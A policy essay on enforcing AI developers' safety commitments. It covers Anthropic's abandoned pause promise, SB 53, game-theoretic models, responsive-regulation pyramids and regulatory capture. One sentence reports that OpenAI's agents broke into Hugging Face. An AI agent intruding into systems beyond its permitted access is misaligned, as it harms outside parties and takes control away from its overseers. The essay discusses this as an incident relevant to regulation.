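When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed, citing its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example. On 19 December it became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan was a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control,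 and describes how Anthropic grades its models, protects their weights and responds to incidents.

Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines tiers of risk without tying any binding safeguards to them. SB 53 therefore applied to the vague document but not to the one containing the promise to pause. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, Anthropic publicly abandoned the promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it from doing so.

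Anthropic can reasonably say that its policy uses broader ideas of risk than the statute does, and that a voluntary document leaves room to experiment. But this defence partly supports the objection, since a company that fears legal liability for its experiments will keep them out of the legal document. OpenAI separated its documents similarly in May 2026. If a maximum fine of $1 million per violation gives companies a reason to do this, a larger fine would give them a stronger reason. Laws against deceiving the public still apply to the voluntary documents, however.

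### Two companies and a month of testing

A simple game shows when a penalty backfires. Suppose companies A and B have each promised to test their next model for an extra month. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | 500, 500 | 350, 600 |
| **A breaks its promise** | 600, 350 | 450, 450 |

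A earns $100 million more by breaking its promise, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break their promises and earn $450 million each. Each would have earned $500 million if both had kept them, perhaps because rushed models cause expensive failures. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose A alone faces a 10% chance of a $1.2 billion fine for breaking its promise, an expected penalty of $120 million. After subtracting that penalty, A would earn $480 million by breaking its promise if B kept its own, or $330 million if both broke them. In either case A would earn $20 million more by keeping its promise, so it does. B still breaks its promise and takes the lead, which leaves A with $350 million, $100 million less than it earned without enforcement. If A can avoid the penalty by withdrawing its promise, it will, and both companies will again earn $450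 million.

When both companies face the same penalty, keeping the promise becomes the best choice for each, whatever the other does. Both then earn $500 million and neither pays a fine. So a company could sensibly support a penalty on itself, as long as its rival faced one too.

Equal fines don't prevent a race if the companies can still withdraw their promises. If B is bound by its promise, A could withdraw, skip the extra month and earn $600 million. B can do the same, so they end up racing again. The fines also have to be equally likely. If A lets evaluators into its offices and B keeps them out, A's chance of being fined might be 10% and B's only 2%. B's expected penalty is then $24 million, which is too small to stop it from breaking its promise, so the law in effect deters only A.

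Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Such a company might prefer a race even to a pause that bound everyone. If B would earn $510 million from a race, perhaps because it expects to overtake A, it would never volunteer for mutual restraint, which pays $500 million. The compulsory penalty would still work, because A would keep its promise regardless, and B would earn $500 million by keeping its own or $480 million by breaking it. Karnofsky's point is therefore a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but a weak one against a law that covers every developer. Such a law will be hard to achieve when some developers are in other countries.

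### Promises and sanctions in a simulated race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, found conditions in which a company does not gain by refusing to promise, contrary to what the objection assumes. They modelled two developers racing for a large prize over about 100 steps. A developer could take precautions at every step, which was slower and more expensive, or skip them and risk a disaster that would wipe out its gains. They then calculated which strategies would spread if developers copied whoever was doing best.

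When skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the model's formulas give two thresholds for the chance of disaster, at about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions without any outside pressure. Below 33%, they do better as a group by taking the risk. Between the two, they would do better if everyone took precautions, but competition leads them to skip precautions.

Han and colleagues first tried sanctions against every developer that took risks. A sanction slowed the offender down, so it was more like a court order to change its practices than a fine. Strong, efficient sanctions also stopped risk-taking below the 33% line, which the researchers count as over-regulation. When sanctions were less efficient, much unsafe behaviour remained between the two lines.

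They then let developers choose whether to commit to safety, and sanctioned only those that committed and cheated. Unsafe behaviour between the lines became rarer than with sanctions alone, and developers remained free to take risks below 33%. This seems to contradict the objection, since nobody had to promise anything. It worked because committed developers took precautions only if their opponent had also committed. A developer that refused gained no advantage, because its opponent would race too. Anthropic's original promise gave its rivals no such reason to commit.

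The model is a guide to incentives and is of little use for judging how dangerous a race should be. It counts only the developers' gains and losses, so it can rate a race with a 30% chance of disaster as desirable, though members of the public who would suffer might disagree. It also assumes that sanctions follow a broken promise without any investigation or trial, whereas outsiders often can't tell whether a real company has broken one. Even in the model, developers who promised safety and then ignored it could survive when punishing them was inefficient.

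### When a government wants fewer safeguards

Some of the strongest pressure to weaken a promise can come from a government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models in order to keep its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. These limits concern what customers may do, so they are separate from the scaling policy, but the pressure to drop them tested the company in a similar way.

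Staff at rival companies saw that the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reports that more than 450 people, almost 400 of them at Google, urged their own leaders to "stand together" and refuse the same demands. The signatories, who later numbered nearly a thousand, were asking both companies to keep their promises.

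They did not get it. Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That label can keep defence contractors from using a company's products in their military work. The contract alone was worth up to 200 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The federal government doesn't always press companies to weaken their safeguards, and in June it ordered Anthropic to suspend a model on national security grounds. But a company can't assume that keeping a promise will please a government that is both a large customer and a possible regulator.

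Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and kept its military limits within days of each other. Mowshowitz concludes that a stand a company takes today is worth more than one it promises to take later. Two decisions by one company are weak evidence for that, but it makes sense that Anthropic treated the two commitments differently. The military limits were easy to understand, and many customers rewarded Anthropic for defending them. Pausing to meet a security standard would have impressed far fewer people, and it would have cost the company much more.

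### Staff ask for help to slow down

On 28 July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

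The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that developers might have to control the pace of progress. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that September. A company can evidently survive a short pause on its own, which weakens the broadest version of Anthropic's defence, but this doesn't show that a company could survive the multi-year pause Karnofsky feared.

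Support for the letter was uneven. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a count from the first evening, in which Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though these shares are rough because LinkedIn is an imperfect staff list. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. The letter is good evidence that many insiders would welcome a rule that bound every company, but the company they would most need to persuade may be one where hardly anyone signed.

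### Notice before a promise gets weaker

The simplest remedy is to make companies wait before a weaker promise takes effect. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its scaling policy "prior to or on its effective date", so it doesn't have to give advance notice. SB 53 isn't much stricter, since a developer that materially changes the framework the law requires has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

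On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, removing the requirement to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Anthropic recorded the change in its changelog and argued that so few employees could steal a model that the change hardly affected the risk. Critics were unconvinced, and one post that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. If a 90-day notice period had applied, Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard or delay the release by 82 days.

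A notice period removes the incentive for rushing to weaken a safety commitment. If a company must wait three months before a change takes effect, it can't use that change to gain a one-month lead over competitors. Staff, customers and legislators would also have time to object while the old commitment still bound the company.

A notice period would have done less to stop the February 2026 change. Karnofsky had been pushing for that change for about a year, so Anthropic could have announced it three months earlier and gone ahead. If a company discovers that a promise is making its models less safe, a regulator should be able to shorten the wait. Improvements need no notice period. Companies would have to publish every change in marked-up form, because they often leave material changes out of their own summaries of the revisions, as Zhu found by comparing successive frameworks.

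### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer that fears falling behind could promise to hold back only if its competitors do. In the two-company game, suppose each company's promise lapses if the other withdraws. If A withdrew, B would race too, and A would earn $450 million instead of $600 million. That is less than the $500 million A would earn by staying in. The committed developers in Han and colleagues' model succeed for the same reason.

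Anthropic's version lacks several things that would make this work. The company decides for itself whether its rivals meet the conditions, and it has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence. Karnofsky admits that Anthropic finds it very hard to know how well its competitors protect their models. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals fell short, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and requires stronger ones only if rivals do well or Anthropic has a clear lead. The new policy therefore doesn't bind Anthropic to the stronger safeguards when nobody knows what its rivals are doing, as the old one did. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could change its mind even about these conditions.

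A stronger version would name the rivals and let an independent body decide whether each had complied. Suppose four developers agreed to run the same tests before each release, starting once all four had signed. If one refused, the other three wouldn't be bound either, so it would gain no lead by refusing. Competitors who agree to delay products may break antitrust law, so a government would probably have to approve the arrangement. It would still fail if one company preferred competing without the tests to having all four run them.

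### Minimum content for every safety plan

If a company weakens its promises instead of keeping them, legislators can set some of the requirements themselves. SB 53 leaves the content of a framework to the developer, but a minimum standard could forbid any release until particular tests were finished and set deadlines for publishing the results. No company could escape these duties by rewriting its framework, and its competitors would have to meet them too.

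Legislators could base part of the standard on promises companies have already made. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared those promises. On risk governance, such as who is responsible for decisions, the median company scored 20%, while a framework combining the best existing practices would score 75%. Karnofsky expects regulators to find it much easier to require things that developers already do. If a company pioneers a good safeguard, regulators might therefore force its rivals to adopt it, which would reward promising more instead of less.

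The policy analyst Dean Ball, however, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. Anthropic's trouble with thresholds supports his argument. It revised the new policy's definition of dramatic AI-driven progress twice, in April and July 2026, and conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". A legislature would have found it even harder to keep up. Minimum standards therefore work much better for routine testing and disclosure than for deciding when to stop training.

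Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where a private expert board writes the rules and a federal regulator supervises it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and license competing private bodies to work out how companies should meet them. In either system, the private bodies could update the rules faster than a legislature could, but the companies would have a strong interest in influencing those bodies.

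Anthropic has said that its safety recommendations would work best if third parties governed every frontier developer. In a proposal to Congress, it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as what Anthropic proposes. Williams and Freund thought in March that the company was not pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument required.

Even with a good minimum standard, someone has to check that companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a minimum standard had the same weakness, open companies would again be more likely to be caught than secretive ones, so fining both the same amount for a violation would put the open companies at a disadvantage.

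## Combining inspection, persuasion and rising penalties

A regulator can go easy on a company that admits a lapse and fixes it, and save its heaviest penalties for one that hides or repeats the lapse. Law professor Ian Ayres and criminologist John Braithwaite set out this approach in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* calls their model arguably the most influential model of enforcement in recent years.

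### The enforcement pyramid

The regulator begins by explaining the rule and asking the company to follow it. If that fails, it moves on to warning letters and fines, and finally to criminal penalties or the loss of a licence, as *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes. Once the company complies, the regulator returns to milder measures. Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the base and very few at the tip.

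Companies break rules for different reasons. A manager who misread a rule may need only advice, but one who calculated that breaking it was profitable needs to face a penalty. The regulator has to stop a company that can't or won't comply. It often can't tell at first which case it is dealing with, so it starts with the least expensive response and learns from what the company does next.

Companies are more likely to follow a regulator's advice when ignoring it could lead to a penalty. Braithwaite's *Limits on violence; limits on responsive regulatory theory* restates the theory's claim that having severe penalties available helps regulators rely on persuasion. A frontier developer will probably not worry about a friendly letter from an official who can fine it at most $1 million.

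Ayres and Braithwaite drew partly on Braithwaite's research on nursing homes, in which fear of sanctions explained almost none of the variation in compliance. That result counts against relying only on penalties and is consistent with using persuasion first.

### One missing test, step by step

Suppose a Californian developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for its ability to evade monitoring, and to publish the result. It then releases a model in Europe and the United States, and the system card has no such result. The table shows how a regulator might escalate. The triggers are invented, but the powers are those officials have in December 2026.

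| Step | Trigger | Who could take it now |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system card lacks the promised result | California's attorney general or the European Commission, by asking informally |
| Formal demand | The company gives no good answer within two weeks | The attorney general, by subpoena; the Commission, by a formal request for information |
| Fine | The company ignores the demand, or omits the result for its next model too | The attorney general, by suing under SB 53; the Commission, under the AI Act |
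| Order to change practices | A third omission, or proof that the company hid a failed test | A Californian judge, if the attorney general sues under older laws; the Commission |
| Suspension | The company disobeys the order, or outside testers find the model dangerous | The Commission, by restricting the model's sale in the EU; no American agency under an AI safety law |

The Commission could take every step itself, as long as the AI Act covers the conduct. In California, the attorney general has to persuade a judge before anyone pays a fine, and has no simple way to suspend a model. The federal government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June, but only by using export controls. So an American official who writes to the developer about the missing test can't credibly warn that suspension is a few steps away.

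The regulator also needs a rule for when to ease penalties and scrutiny. If the developer finds that its staff tested only an early version of the model, reruns the test and publishes the result, the regulator could close the case with a letter. If the case had reached a fine, the regulator might return the developer to ordinary checks after receiving complete reports for its next two models. Publishing the rule in advance would give a company under close scrutiny a reason to improve.

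### Evidence from reviews and refineries

In his 2016 essay, Braithwaite welcomed the finding by Schell-Busey and colleagues that a mixture of measures deters corporate crime. He judged their conclusions credible despite the limits of their data, and thought studies outside their review made those conclusions more persuasive. His web page, *Responsive regulation*, lists the review among publications that show his approach is effective.

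That overstates the review's findings. Even if a mixture of measures works, the review didn't compare regulators who start gently and escalate with regulators who fine first and advise later. Braithwaite's essay left open how to combine punishment and persuasion, which is the question the pyramid is supposed to answer.

Air-pollution rules in the United States provide better evidence on escalation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state regulators classify the worst offenders as "high priority violators", who face closer scrutiny and larger fines. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer's 2019 draft of *Escalation of Scrutiny* describes how this system treated a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene. Regulators made the refinery a high priority violator and doubled its fine for a small release the next year.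 The refinery then invested twice in pollution control, and in 2013 regulators returned it to ordinary scrutiny.

In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate what would happen if regulators stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. If regulators kept total fines the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep pollution damage the same, they would have to raise fines by 519%.

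Escalating fines can deter violations as well as flat fines while charging companies much less. Suppose a factory has a valve that has leaked once and will leak ten more times unless the factory replaces it for $500,000. A flat fine of $55,000 per leak makes replacement worthwhile, because ten more fines would cost $550,000. But even if the factory replaces the valve immediately, it still pays $55,000 for the first leak. If the regulator instead charges $5,000 for the first leak and $55,000 for each later one, the factory has the same reason to replace the valve and pays only $5,000. Lower fines are also easier to collect, since companies have less reason to fight them.

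The EPA estimates come from a model of how plants weigh fines against investments, so they depend on its assumptions. The 2019 draft put the rise in pollution damage at 267%, well above the published figure. The study supports heavier penalties for repeat offenders, but because it compares ways of setting penalties, it doesn't show that a regulator should begin with friendly advice.

The valve example also shows a weakness of escalation. A factory that knows about the faulty valve before the first leak risks only $5,000 by waiting. This would be a serious problem with AI companies, because a single early release might be worth $100 million to them.

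Closer scrutiny could make up for a small first fine. Suppose that for two years after its first breach, a developer needs an inspector's approval for every release, and each approval takes a week. If a month's delay costs $100 million, a week costs about $25 million, so eight releases would cost the developer $200 million even without a fine. Breaking the promise would lose money on average if the chance of being caught exceeded one in two. This penalty also grows with the value of a lead over competitors, unlike a fine that legislators set years earlier.

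### What Amodei's plan would add

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 (Amodei, 2026). The proposed rules would give a regulator much of what it needs for both ends of the pyramid.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the proposals. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with much the same access as an employee. The government could block training or a release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using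 a much more capable model to improve future ones.

Embedded evaluators could raise a missing test with staff before a release, when it is easiest to fix. The power to block a model would give the company a reason to listen. Legislators would have to decide what steps come between a warning and a block, such as how much a company should pay for ignoring the warning.

The waiting period would give a regulator time to use the lower steps. In 60 days, the regulator could ask for a missing test, set a two-week deadline and hold a hearing before the company used the model to build its successor. The wait wouldn't help with an early public release, because it applies only to research on future models. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, so the agency could impose longer waits on developers with poor records.

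Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumes that companies apply the wait consistently.

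Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore end them without breaching anything. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

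Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed. He may be too pessimistic about parts of the plan, since Amodei points out that a White House accord has already called for steps similar to embedded evaluators.

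### Private regulators with a government licence

Gallagher describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to license competing private bodies, from which every AI company would have to buy regulatory services. These bodies could do much of the technical work.

A private regulator could pay salaries that attract experienced AI engineers. It could also handle the lower steps of the pyramid by advising developers and setting deadlines. If a developer still refused to comply, the regulator could refer it to the government for a fine or suspension.

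Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as polluters in Gujarat did when they chose their own auditors. To discourage lenient regulation, the government could apply a second pyramid to the private regulators, with warnings for careless work and loss of the licence for persistent failure. It would still need a way to tell good regulators from bad ones. For self-driving cars it could compare crash rates, but it can't compare the rates of AI catastrophes that have never happened. It would have to recheck a sample of each regulator's work, and so would need to hire some of the scarce experts that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

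### Rewards for keeping a promise

A government can also reward companies that comply. Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politicians remain hostile to regulation. He proposes that developers that lead on safety get priority in federal procurement and faster security clearances. He also suggests tax credits for safety research, tax breaks for customers who buy certified models, and a presidential medal.

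Even a very rich company might respond to a modest tax credit, because the credit would affect how it spends its next dollar. Arbel gives the example of OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but, he writes, gave the team 1% to 2%. A subsidy for computing power that auditors confirmed was used for safety research would have made that promise cheaper to keep.

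Another advantage of procurement preference over a fine is that a buyer can require a company to prove that it complied, while an enforcer has to discover and prove a breach before it can fine one. A developer that shut out evaluators would not qualify. But this works only if the buyer wants stronger safeguards, and in February the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove some.

Arbel cites a workplace safety programme whose members can fly a flag at their sites and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. Sites need a good safety record to join, so the lower rates don't show that the flag halves injuries.

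Companies may also put more effort into qualifying for a reward than into becoming safer. For this reason, Braithwaite (2002) argued in *Rewards and Regulation* that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation. A developer could, for example, relabel ordinary research as safety research to claim Arbel's tax credit. Arbel wants audits to deal with this problem, though he thinks developers would gain too little from cheating to bother.

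*When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward* (Kolieb, 2015) turns the pyramid into a "regulatory diamond" by adding encouragement for companies to go beyond what the law requires. Rewards are better suited to that purpose than to responding to a breach. If a government paid a developer to start running a test it had already promised, other developers would have a reason to stop running theirs.

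### Who would control the regulator

David Sacks, a White House adviser, has called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by supporting rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

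Parts of the plan seem inconsistent with this accusation. The rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt small start-ups, although they would apply to a new competitor just as it began to threaten the leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability. A company seeking a favorable federal law would usually ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

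A regulator that relies on persuasion can gradually be captured by the companies it oversees. An inspector who has spent months giving a company friendly advice may hesitate to recommend a fine, especially if the inspector hopes to work there. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting public interest groups see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and bring a case themselves if the regulator does nothing.

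Under such a rule, the Midas Project could have taken its complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers to court. It would probably need staff with security clearance to see the most sensitive evidence, and the law would have to let judges dismiss weak cases quickly.

### Who would do the inspecting

Cohen told Stanton that the country needs AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies". Responsive regulation requires a lot of this expertise, because inspectors have to know each company's record and judge whether it is making an honest effort. In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013), Mascini writes that even in established industries, regulators have found gradual escalation hard to put into practice.

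Inspection is more manageable because there are few frontier developers. Anthropic hosts six evaluators from METR, so the same arrangement at ten developers would take only 60 people. Escalation also lets regulators send inspectors where they are most needed. Blundell and colleagues estimated in a 2019 draft that, without rising fines, regulators would need 220% more inspections.

A weak regulator can also escalate by bringing in allies. Braithwaite developed this idea, which he calls networked escalation, for poor countries that struggle to control powerful corporations. An American state is in a somewhat similar position when facing a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If a developer ignored California's warnings, the state's attorney general could share evidence with the European Commission, alert the developer's insurers and largest customers, or ask other states to join a lawsuit.

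### If the first failure is irreversible

Rising penalties give a company several chances, which is dangerous if a single breach could cause a catastrophe. Suppose each breach carries a 1% risk of irreversible disaster, and the regulator suspends a company after catching it three times. If the regulator catches every breach, the risk of disaster before the suspension is about 3%. If it catches only half, the company will commit six breaches on average before being suspended, and the risk rises to almost 6%.

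The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that slowing AI development is enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's proposals to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when they need to stop.

A regulator could partly answer this objection by starting at different steps for different breaches. It could respond to a late report with advice, because it would have time to try something else if that failed. If a developer skipped a test for an ability that could cause a catastrophe, the regulator could block the model at once and discuss the reasons afterwards.

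Better still, the law could bar the developer from going ahead until it had passed the test, much as drug companies need approval before they sell a new medicine. The regulator would then not have to catch the company several times before stopping it. The most dangerous models would need approval before training or internal use, since models can cause harm before release.

Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects disputes over its decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is still immature. A regulator that blocks a safe model causes a costly delay for no benefit, and one that approves a dangerous model may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Lifland still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with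 China, neither of which an American regulator could secure by enforcing American companies' promises.
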